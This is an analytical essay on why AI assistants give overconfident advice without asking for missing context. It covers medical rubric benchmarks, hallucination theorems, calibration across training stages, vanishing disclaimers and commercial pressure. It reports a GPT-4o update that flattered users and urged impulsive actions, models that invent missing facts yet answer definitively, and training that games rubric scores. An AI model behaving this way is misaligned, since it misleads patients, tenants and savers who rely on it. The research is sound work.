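Some medical tests now give credit for caution. OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025, with 5,000 health questions. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each question, and a grading model applies it one criterion at a time. Some criteria reward a reply for asking about missing context or for sending someone to hospital in an emergency. The score is the total as a share of the points available, so the assistant that named a painkiller without asking about other medicines could lose marks for not asking, whereas a licensing exam would not have offered marks for that question.

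A successor, HealthBench Professional, was released in April 2026 and covers tasks that clinicians bring to an assistant. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and long replies lose points so that padding doesn't raise the score. Becker's Physician Leadership reported in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that about a third of the examples come from physicians deliberately looking for weaknesses. The test contains 3.5 times the normal share of the hardest conversations.

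The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports the launch results. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of ChatGPT for medical staff. Physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8. These results should be treated with care because OpenAI built the test and came first in it. The earlier GPT-5 had scored 46.2, so the newer model added 1.9 points and the clinical product added another 10.9.

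Developers have released newer models since then, but a higher score on HealthBench Professional would still be little evidence of how well a model would handle the man with the sore back. Clinicians usually know which facts matter and include them, so a model can serve them well without being good at questioning patients. The test also has only about two criteria per question on average, compared with more than eleven in HealthBench, which leaves fewer chances to reward a model for asking a good question.

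Rubrics also tend to miss mistakes their writers didn't expect. Suppose a rubric for the sore back gives points for asking about other medicines and for saying when to see a doctor. If two replies do both, but one recommends a hundred times the safe dose, they receive the same score unless another criterion covers the dose.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how often this happens. They had OpenAI's o3 model answer questions from the medical tests HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. They then had other models insert one error into each answer, leaving the rest unchanged, and scored both versions with the test's own rubric. The 13 kinds of error included wrong doses, missed drug conflicts, overconfidence and failure to ask for needed information.

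On all three tests, the most common result was a tie. Farrow and colleagues calculated how often the original answer scored higher, counting a tie as half. A perfect rubric would reach 1 and random scoring 0.5. HealthBench did best, at 0.599, and HealthBench Professional was close to chance. On HealthBench, the share of pairs in which the original scored higher was only about 20 percentage points larger than the share in which the damaged answer did. The original scored higher in most pairs for just 3 of the 13 kinds of error.

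Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, examined 117 pairs from HealthBench, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed strongly about wrong doses and numerical thresholds, which were among the errors that rubrics caught least often. They agreed less about overconfidence, because a reply can overstate its certainty and still recommend the right treatment.

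Farrow and colleagues planted the errors, so the pairs do not show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. No one verified that the original answers were free of errors, so some ties may be between two bad answers, which is less worrying than a tie between a good answer and a bad one. But when two other grading models rescored part of the HealthBench sample, a tie was still the most common outcome, so the problem is not limited to one grader.

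Adding criteria for known kinds of error helped. On a sample from HealthBench, the new criteria caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors, but they also flagged some real studies as invented. Checking each claim against web searches caught the planted error in about 78% of the pairs that had tied, but it also flagged something in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct.

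Developers can train models on rubric scores as well as report them. Farrow and colleagues cite projects in which such training raised HealthBench scores, and another study in which it made answers more complete but less accurate. Kalai and colleagues' reasoning about exams therefore applies to rubrics too. If no criterion covers the dose, training on the rubric does not reward the model for getting the dose right.

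Law and finance also have tests that give credit for caution, such as PRBench and LexPilot. Farrow and colleagues tested only medical rubrics, but legal rubrics could have the same gap. A criterion that rewards asking where the tenant's flat is would detect an assistant that never asks, but not one that asks and then states the wrong deadline for that location.

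## The view that the failures begin in pretraining

An assistant may ask where a tenant's flat is and still state the wrong deadline, because it has the facts of her case but not the rule. Kalai and colleagues trace such mistakes to pretraining, which comes before raters compare replies or exams reward guesses. They prove two theorems, one on telling true statements from false ones and one on facts that the training text seldom mentions. Both assume that the training text contains no errors. This is a best case, since real text contains many, and the model still makes things up.

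### Writing is harder than judging

Imagine a large pile of statements. Half come from the training text and are true, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can sort the pile with a simple rule, which is to accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Let err_iiv be the share of the pile that this rule sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and let err be the share of falsehoods in what the model itself writes. Then

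err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, which is usually tiny compared with |E|. For a person's birthday, for example, one date is right and 364 are wrong. The term δ is the difference between the share of the training text that the rule accepts and the share of the model's writing that it accepts. If the rule misclassifies 10% of the pile and both corrections are small, at least about 20% of what the model writes is false.

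The doubling has two sources. Each falsehood that the rule wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. True statements that the rule wrongly rejects lead to errors less directly. If δ is small, rejected statements are about as common in the model's writing as in the training text. Most of the rejected statements the model writes must be false, because true statements are scarce and each rejected one has a low probability.

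The theorem depends on δ being small, which is a weak form of calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. If δ were large, raising or lowering the probabilities of all the accepted statements together would improve the model's predictions, and training should already have made such a simple change. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never write a falsehood, but it would predict the training text very badly.

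This also limits how far the theorem applies to finished assistants. Kalai and colleagues write that an aligned model should not hallucinate and so should be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it should withhold claims that a pretrained model would make. The theorem explains how the false statements originate but does not rule out removing them in later training.

### Facts seen only once

The other theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which no pattern predicts. Each question has one right answer, and knowing the answers to other questions does not help. The training text contains N examples, each giving either the right answer or an abstention. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of these examples that answer a question the text answers exactly once. With at least 99% probability,

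err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Kalai and colleagues give birthdays as the example. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

The guaranteed error rate is the singleton rate minus some correction terms. With 364 possible wrong dates, 100 million training examples and no calibration gap, the corrections total 2 percentage points and the guaranteed rate is 18%. With 1 million examples, they exceed 12 points and the guaranteed rate falls below 8%. Kalai and colleagues' supplement also describes a calibrated model whose error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, so for large amounts of text the bound is nearly as high as it could be.

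The errors come from facts that the model never saw, rather than from facts it saw once, which it could memorise. Counting the facts seen once, or singletons, is a way of estimating how many it never saw. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings were of species she saw only once, then roughly one in five of her next sightings should be of a species new to her.

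Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem, because the theorem already allows for text that includes it. A calibrated model says "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears in the text. But the people who wrote the text said it when they themselves lacked the answer, regardless of whether a future model would know it.

### Rare diseases, minor cases and local taxes

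Kalai and colleagues do not apply the theorem to medicine, law or finance, and extending it to them requires care. Some professional facts clearly resemble an obscure birthday. An odd reaction to a drug may be described in a single case report, a county court's decision may never be cited by a later judgment, and the rate of a town's hotel tax may appear only on the town's website. The theorem concerns how often people write about a fact, which can differ from how often it comes up in life. Many articles may discuss a disease that has only a few hundred patients, and a charge that thousands of people pay may appear on one page.

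Many professional facts are also less arbitrary than birthdays. The outcome of a minor case usually follows, at least loosely, from rules that other judgments repeat. And some questions have few plausible answers. If deposit deadlines came in only five lengths, each question would have four wrong answers, and the correction 2/min|E_c| would be 50 points. A singleton rate of 20% would then not guarantee any minimum error rate, though a model might still guess the tenant's deadline badly.

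Professional facts also go out of date. A tax threshold that thousands of pages repeated until last year is not a singleton, but the model may still state it confidently after the law has changed. The theorems do not cover such errors because they assume error-free training text. They also assume that users ask about the same things, in the same proportions, as appear in that text. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and expect even higher error rates where it does not hold.

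Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that invented references are an awkward case for their account. Books and articles are mentioned repeatedly on authors' web pages, in CVs and in other people's reference lists, so few of them should appear only once in the training data. Yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate, but something else must cause these errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Their extreme example of an unsuitable model is an old design that uses only the two preceding words to predict the next. After "completely out of", it has no information about whether the sentence began with "She" or "He", so it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time.

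The same caution applies to legal citations. Later judgments quote a leading case many times, so the rarity of the fact is a poor explanation if an assistant garbles the case's name or invents a similar one.

### Text that leaves nothing out

Rarity in the training data does not explain the assistant's failure with the man with the sore back either. Warnings about combining painkillers with other medicines are common in medical writing, and the assistant could probably have recited them if he had asked, but it failed to ask him what other medicines he took.

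Another argument about pretraining attributes this to text that gives a complete set of facts before a finished answer. Textbook cases and exam questions give the patient's age, symptoms and current medicines before the treatment, and a worked example in a tax guide states the income and residence before calculating the bill. The answer usually comes without hedging, since the writer designed the case. The conversations in which professionals draw such facts out of clients mostly happen in private. A model that learned from such text might treat a bare question as if it were also complete.

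The hypothesis is plausible, but pretraining text also contains online forums where the first reply to a legal question is often "Which state are you in?" Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by pretraining otherwise identical models on text with more or fewer such exchanges, then giving each model the tenant's question. A weaker test is to compare one model before and after its later training. If the pretraining text were the main cause, the pretrained model should already be bad at noticing missing facts, and later training should not make it much worse.

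Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *AbstentionBench*. Their test contains more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked. One example is "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?", which depends on the dog's weight. Caveats and partial answers that point out what is missing count as abstentions. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains.

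Kirichenko and colleagues tested a pretrained Llama 3.1 model and three later versions from Tulu 3, a project that published a copy of its model after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly raised recall, for example on questions with a false premise. But recall on questions with missing context, which are the closest to the three scenes, fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that open datasets for later training contain too few questions of this kind.

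That explanation applies the idea behind the professional-text argument to the next stage of training. Example conversations in which the user always supplies enough information could teach the same habit as textbooks, and more directly, because they show the model how an assistant replies. The result does not fully rule out pretraining as a cause. A language model judged the replies, and the researchers checked its accuracy (88%) on finished assistants. A pretrained model may ramble or continue with another question, which is harder to classify.

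The last stage of Tulu 3's training, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, lowered recall again. The 24% average drop that Ravikumar cites comes from a follow-up in which Kirichenko and colleagues compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B with the ordinary assistants their developers had started from. The drop appeared even in mathematics and science, where the extra training had made s1.1's answers more accurate. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed the same or fell. In its reasoning, s1.1 often expressed doubt or invented a missing fact, but it still gave a definite final answer.

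### Confidence after each stage

Confidence changes differently from abstention. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes pretrained models as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. It cites OpenAI's GPT-4 report for the claim that later training harms calibration even when accuracy improves.

An early experiment suggested that much of this harm is easy to reverse. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a model looked badly miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, but that a single temperature setting of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests. A temperature T raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 2.5, probabilities of 95% and 5% for two options become about 76% and 24%. The order of the options stays the same, so the adjustment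 can work only if the model is still less confident in the answers it is more likely to get wrong.

That study measured the probabilities of fixed options, whereas *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) studied answers in the model's own words. The researchers sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning ("Paris" and "It's Paris") and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Pretrained models were well calibrated by this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence. Assistants trained with reinforcement learning were not, and neither were pretrained models that reasoned step by step before answering. The researchers argue that calibration arises in pretraining when a model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Step-by-step reasoning makes that hard,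 so some miscalibration comes from how the model reaches an answer and not from raters.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, isolated the preference stage more closely by comparing the supervised and preference-trained versions of four open models (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3) on 500 multiple-choice questions. Overconfidence, measured as the average probability of the chosen option minus the share of right answers, rose in all four models, by 0.093 on average, while accuracy hardly changed. With that average increase, a model that had been 70% sure and right 70% of the time would be about 79% sure after preference training and still right 70% of the time.

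Moon's result also supports the earlier finding about temperature. With a temperature fitted to each version, calibration error was nearly the same before and after preference training, and confidence separated right from wrong answers about equally well. Preference training seems to have exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information in it. But someone reading advice about a deposit sees the wording, not the probabilities, so they cannot make this correction.

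In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five pretrained models and the assistants built from them on 22,267 factual questions. They counted confident errors, the most dangerous kind, in which a model gives a wrong answer an average probability of at least 95%. The pretrained models were wrong on 42% to 54% of the questions but made confident errors on only 0.2% to 0.5%. The assistants made confident errors on 2.5% to 9.3%. In the Tulu 3 series, the rate rose from 0.28% after pretraining to 1.16% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.83% after the final stage, which followed preference training.

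This fits the theorem on rare facts surprisingly well. Pretrained models often got obscure facts wrong, but they usually gave the wrong answer a low probability. An abstention rule based on confidence could have caught most of those errors, but it would have missed many of the assistants' errors.

The size of the increase is less certain because the pretrained models answered in a plain format with a few examples, while the assistants used their usual chat format. Huang and colleagues therefore also tested three assistants in the plain format.

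| Model family | Confident errors, pretrained | Assistant, chat format | Assistant, plain format | Share of the increase that remains in plain format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

They conclude that changes inside the model account for most of the increase. Their own counts, which were used to calculate the last column, barely support that for Mistral and don't support it for the other two. The choice of measure also matters. In a check on the effect of conversational filler words, pretrained Mistral made 1,341 confident errors and a version with supervised fine-tuning made 1,473, a far smaller difference than the table suggests.

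### Separating the stages

False statements about obscure facts are present before preference training, and the theorems give a good reason to expect them. Overconfidence in the model's probabilities grows with preference training, although some of the growth starts earlier. In Tulu 3, answering despite missing context got worse during supervised training, before preference training began. Preference training in the same series mostly made abstention more common, but Moon found that it also made the model more overconfident. Moon's four models also scored better after preference training under a rule that penalised wrong answers. The claim that preference training makes advice worse does not fit all of these results.

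None of these stage comparisons measured agreement with a mistaken patient or the quality of a referral, so they don't change Shapira and colleagues' findings on how far raters are to blame for sycophancy. They also used short factual questions or exam-style problems more than real requests for advice, and most of the models were small.

A deeper difficulty is that each stage changes several things at once. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training use different conversations, formats and training rules, and preference training starts from the model that the supervised stage produced. Moon calls his comparison observational for this reason. His four models are also not independent examples, since OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 use nearly the same recipe.

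Two experiments hold more of this constant. *The Alignment Paradox* compares ordinary direct preference optimization with a version that limits how far training can push the chosen reply ahead of the rejected one. On Mistral-7B, the limit cut confident errors by up to 35.3%. This is fair evidence that the preference-training rule itself contributes to them. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained one model on the same data using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, with an average calibration error of 0.034, but the other two methods did not fix the underlying miscalibration.

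That seems to conflict with the increase in confident errors after Tulu 3's supervised stage. The training data may explain the difference, because *Know When You're Wrong* used examples that asked whether the model's own answers were right, which ordinary example conversations seldom do. That paper's model had also already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration but doesn't show how it affects a freshly pretrained model.

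The result can also depend on when confidence is measured. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began to reason, while supervised fine-tuning made confidence less useful for choosing among finished chains of reasoning. Studies that each measure confidence at only one of these points could therefore attribute the same fault to different training stages.

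## The view that commercial pressure keeps advice direct

Comparing training stages can show when a model became overconfident, but not why a developer would keep the data and rewards that made it so. One possible reason is that direct advice attracts customers. Suppose the tenant tries two assistants. One asks where her flat is, and the other gives her a deadline and a letter she can send tonight. She will probably prefer the second, and she may rate it highly and return to it weeks before she learns whether the deadline was right. A developer that tracked ratings and return visits would see the cautious assistant doing worse, even if better training methods and tests were available.

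This account requires only that users reward directness, developers measure that reward, and the measurement influences which model they release. It does not require anyone to want bad advice.

### Would users leave?

In September 2025 OpenAI blamed hallucinations on training and tests that reward guessing. Wei Xing, an academic, replied that month in The Conversation, arguing that a chatbot that often abstained would lose its users and that estimating uncertainty requires computation. If he is right, companies would still have a business reason to let chatbots guess even if the tests improved.

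The amount of computation needed to abstain or ask a question depends on the method. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, a model generates at least two answers and abstains when two disagree, and a method that compares ten answers uses roughly ten times as much computation as a single reply. But a model can also learn to abstain within one reply, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did on about half of SimpleQA's questions, and asking the tenant where she lives takes fewer words than drafting her letter. Developers also pay for extra computation when they think it improves a product. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a service for paying American users who link their bank accounts, and its default model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, reasons before it answers. The cost of computation therefore explains the behaviour of free assistants better than that of paid ones.

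The prediction about users is harder to check. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and Engadget's *Never use ChatGPT for these five tasks* put the number above 900 million in 2026. Between those dates, OpenAI released models that abstain on SimpleQA far more often than o4-mini did. Users did not leave in large numbers, but few people ask a chatbot SimpleQA's obscure questions, so most may never have noticed the added caution, and ChatGPT might have grown faster without it. A proper test would randomly give users versions that differ only in how often they abstain and count how many still use each version months later.

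People who want a direct answer can find another assistant. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* reports a January 2026 survey of Americans who use AI for health information. Of these, 84% used ChatGPT and 49% used Gemini, so at least 33% used both. If one assistant declined to name a painkiller, many users could ask the other.

Advertising may add to the pressure, because it earns more when people use the assistant more. Hindustan Times' *Last resort to reality* reported in January 2026 that OpenAI would show advertisements to users of its free plan and its low-cost Go plan, though not in conversations about sensitive subjects such as health. OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence answers, but the newspaper said this claim still lacked independent verification. But a developer that wants longer conversations has some reason to like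 clarifying questions, because users who reply stay longer. Other users may give up when asked a question, so the commercial effect depends on how many reply.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of user approval changing a model is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

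A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose, for illustration, that an agreeable reply scores 1 point lower than a correction on the main signal but 2 points higher on user ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the agreeable reply scores 0.4 points lower overall. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the agreeable reply scores 0.2 points higher, and under Shapira and colleagues' condition even light training will then make agreement more common.

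OpenAI's checks before release mostly missed the problem. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI required for launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial comparing versions, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and says it did so because of the positive signals from users. On Sunday night, two days after the release, the company changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

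Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, and to block a launch over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems even when user trials went well. Until then it had used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress. This complicates Kalai and colleagues' argument that scores influence development, because at least one developer measured false claims but did not normally block a release over the results.

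In its first explanation, published a few days after the update, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That might correct the tenant's assistant, since she will be annoyed when her landlord points out the right deadline. It would help the saver less, because he could stay pleased with his index fund for years while paying more in credit card interest than the fund earns.

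OpenAI's posts show that user approval influenced both the model's training and the decision to launch it, but a revenue motive is an inference. The company withdrew the model within days even though early users had liked it. A developer with no interest in money could make the same mistake by treating a thumbs-up as proof that an answer had helped. This would be an easy mistake to make, since a study in *Science* found that people trusted agreeable models more. Better evidence of a commercial motive would be a record of a developer rejecting a more careful model because fewer people came back to it.

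### Disappearing disclaimers

Evidence on medical disclaimers covers a longer period than a single faulty update. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released from 2022 to 2025 on 500 questions from common online searches. The questions covered symptoms and treatment, emergencies, drug safety, mental health and test results. Between February and April 2025, they put each question to each model three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the reply made clear that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

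| Year of release | Average share of answers with a disclaimer | Results for individual models |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo 26.3% (the only model) |
| 2023 | 12.4% | GPT-4 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 14.7%, Grok Beta 6% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2%, Claude 3 Opus 7.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8%, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 0% |

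The averages don't show the large differences between developers, and the starting figure comes from one model. Disclaimer rates also varied by subject from the start. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but 0.3% of those about drug safety, so the man with the sore back would have been unlikely to see one in any year.

Sharma and colleagues also tested models on 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin images, and report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 average looks too low, because Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers in 26.0% to 68.8% of its answers, depending on the type of image, and weighting the four 2025 models equally gives an average of about 10%.

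The fall within one model line is more informative. For mammograms, the share dropped from 11.7% in the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to 1.7% in August and 0% in November. OpenAI has said that its main updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT changed personality and helpfulness and involved new training after pretraining. If the tested versions differed in the same way, this later training is a more likely cause of the drop than pretraining.

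The developers' reasons for these changes are less clear. Sharma and colleagues suggest that models may put fluency and user engagement first, but acknowledge that they can't tell which design changes removed the disclaimers. They also found that models that interpreted the images more accurately used fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. Developers may have dropped the warnings because the answers had improved, or neither change may have caused the other.

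A drop in disclaimers doesn't necessarily mean a drop in referrals. The disclaimer count excluded advice to consult a physician, which was still common in the mental-health answers that *Curbside Chatbots* audited. In law, though, referrals have also declined. These findings don't show whether disclaimers protect the people who read them.

### Terms of use and product promises

Developers kept warnings about professional advice in their terms while disclaimers disappeared from answers. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Some outlets reported that ChatGPT would stop giving legal and financial advice. PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded* traced the story to one misreading of the policy. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*,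 an alert from the law firm Baker Donelson, explained that people could still ask for such advice and that the wording was essentially an attempt to limit liability.

The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that takes effect on 20 November 2026 instead prohibits "building or offering AI tools" that give others licensed advice without a professional. A tenant who asks about her own deposit no longer seems to break the rule, but a company selling a deposit-advice chatbot might. The policies also require human review before anyone automates high-stakes legal, medical or financial actions. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* of August 2025 requires safeguards such as human oversight and disclosure that AI is involved when Claude's legal or financial output goes to consumers, but not in dealings between businesses, and neither company's rules require an assistant to ask the tenant where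 she lives.

Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes terms of use as a way for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to shift liability to users. A warning in the terms also has a commercial advantage over one in the answer, because it doesn't annoy people reading the answer. This could explain why disclaimers disappeared from answers but not from the terms. That is an inference about motive, though, and the reason may simply be that company lawyers write the terms while other people train the models.

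OpenAI makes larger promises in its product announcements about asking users for context and referring them to clinicians. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a service that can draw on a user's medical records but is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. More than 260 physicians helped shape its answers, including how urgently it encourages people to see a clinician. In June, OpenAI claimed in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that GPT-5.5 Instant, which was available to free users, was better at spotting urgent cases, asking for relevant context and explaining uncertainty. At the wider American launch in July, OpenAI said it was still working on how ChatGPT asks for missing context and recognises when someone may need professional care.

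These claims count against the simplest commercial theory, because OpenAI advertises the behaviour that is supposed to drive users away. But they are the company's own claims, and ChatGPT Health judged urgency poorly in the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues.

The finance announcement is more revealing because it includes sample answers. OpenAI writes that a helpful response should account for debts and goals and be clear about when more information is needed. In both samples, a user asks for a plan to save a little more. One answer, written without access to any accounts, proposes six steps and mentions automatic transfers of $75 or $150 a week. The other uses linked accounts to set monthly spending limits and recommends saving $500 a month automatically. Neither answer includes a question for the user or mentions debt. General tips may be adequate for such a harmless request, but OpenAI chose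 to advertise these answers, so they are fair evidence of what the company expects customers to like.

Linked records let a developer supply missing facts without making the assistant ask for them. The saver's credit card debt would show up if he connected the card, and the back patient's morning tablets might appear in his medical record if a doctor prescribed them. The answer can then be direct and better informed. The method fails when the user hasn't linked the relevant account, and bank statements and blood tests don't show which country's law governs a lease.

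Referral can also become part of the product. OpenAI plans to let users schedule a session with a tax expert through Intuit, a financial software company, without leaving ChatGPT. Such partnerships give developers much more reason to refer people to paid services than to send the saver to a free debt adviser.

### Lawsuits, licences and business customers

Direct answers can also be expensive. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* reports that the insurer Nippon is suing OpenAI for $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, and wants a court to permanently ban the company from practising law. The article notes that lawyers risk malpractice claims and disbarment for reckless advice, while AI chatbots have so far faced neither. A ban could matter more to OpenAI than the damages, because the company would have to decide which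 legal questions ChatGPT may answer.

However, licensing rules don't necessarily lead assistants to ask better questions. OpenAI's policies apply to tailored advice, and assistants tailor advice by asking clarifying questions. An assistant that asks where the flat is and then states the local deadline acts more like a lawyer than one that gives general rules and recommends a solicitor. A developer worried mainly about licensing might prefer the general answer, even though it helps the tenant less.

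The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Engadget reports that OpenAI has since added parental controls and revised its responses to people in crisis with input from more than 170 clinicians. The timing suggests that lawsuits can change a product, though public criticism and the company's own concern could have led to the same changes.

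Many penalties for bad advice fall on the user. Damien Charlotin, a law and data science researcher, keeps a database of more than 2,000 court decisions involving material fabricated by AI, according to Engadget. People representing themselves account for 1,175 of the records and lawyers for 815. When a judge fines one of them for citing an invented case, the developer pays nothing and is affected only if customers start to demand more reliable tools.

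Business customers can more easily make that demand. A bank can test an assistant on its own documents before buying it, and it bears the loss if the assistant misreads a filing. At least one supplier, Writer, has reason to look for such problems, since Zhao and colleagues did their study of financial questions there. But the large drops in accuracy they measured suggest that customer demand has not yet fixed the problem.

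More careful behavior developed for professional customers may not reach other users. GPT-5.4's higher score inside ChatGPT for Clinicians doesn't help the man with the sore back, who would be using a different product. Healthcare Dive quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that newer GPT models in general are more likely to ask follow-up questions and direct users to professional evaluation. The useful test for the man is whether the free version asks about his morning tablets.

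## The case for direct answers

If a man with a sore back has no doctor, an assistant that only tells him to see one gives him nothing he can use. People who defend direct answers start from cases like this. They compare a model's advice with what the user would otherwise have had, which may be a web search, a friend's guess or nothing, and they count a needless refusal as a harm in itself.

### People without an adviser

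The shortage is easiest to see in law. Low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their civil legal problems, according to *The Justice Gap* (2022), a report by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the United States. The organisations the corporation funds turn away 49% of the eligible people who come to them. The report's survey dates from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it measures the need but not what people now do about it. For England and Wales, The Law Society's *Find out what your clients need* reports that 32% of people had an unmet legal need and only 19% had a need and got help with it.

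KFF (2026), an American health research organisation, polled 1,343 adults and found that 32% had used AI for health information in the past year. Most wanted a quick answer, but 19% of these users gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, the figures were 29% and 38%. West Health, a group of American non-profit organisations, ran a survey with Gallup that found a larger difference by income. Its *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that 32% of recent users earning less than $24,000 a year turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more.

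The same survey limits the argument. Of the recent users, 84% still saw a provider, so for most of them the model added to professional advice. The finding that 14% skipped a visit because of what the AI told them can support either side. Some of them avoided a pointless fee and others may have missed an illness, but the survey doesn't show how many were in each group.

A financial adviser's fee could use up much of what a small saver stands to gain, so the saver with the credit card debt might well ask a friend instead. In Powdthavee's experiment, lay people endorsed fraudulent investments more often than the models did, which suggests that a friend would be worse than a model at spotting fraud.

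### Accurate advice and better decisions

Some models match professionals on particular tasks. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared how nurses and two chatbots performed triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care, on about 1,500 children, with physicians' assessments as the standard. ChatGPT 4o agreed with the physicians on 76.1% of the children, nurses on 53.1% and Grok 3 on 47.0%. A parent's choice of chatbot could therefore matter more than the choice between a chatbot and a nurse.

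The access argument relies on a lower standard, because the model only has to do better than a person deciding alone. The review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* found that language models chose the right level of care in 58% to 70% of cases on average, depending on the study, while lay people did so in 47% to 62%.

However, a more accurate adviser doesn't necessarily produce better decisions. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 600 lay people in Germany. Each participant read a real patient's description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, then saw advice and chose again. Advice from Ada, a symptom-checking app, raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%. ChatGPT's answer left accuracy almost unchanged, at 54.8%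 before and 54.2% after.

The trial took place in March 2024 with a much older version of ChatGPT, and participants read a prepared answer they could not reply to. Even so, the result weakens the access argument, because people chose no better after reading ChatGPT's answer than they had alone.

### Useful hedges and stock disclaimers

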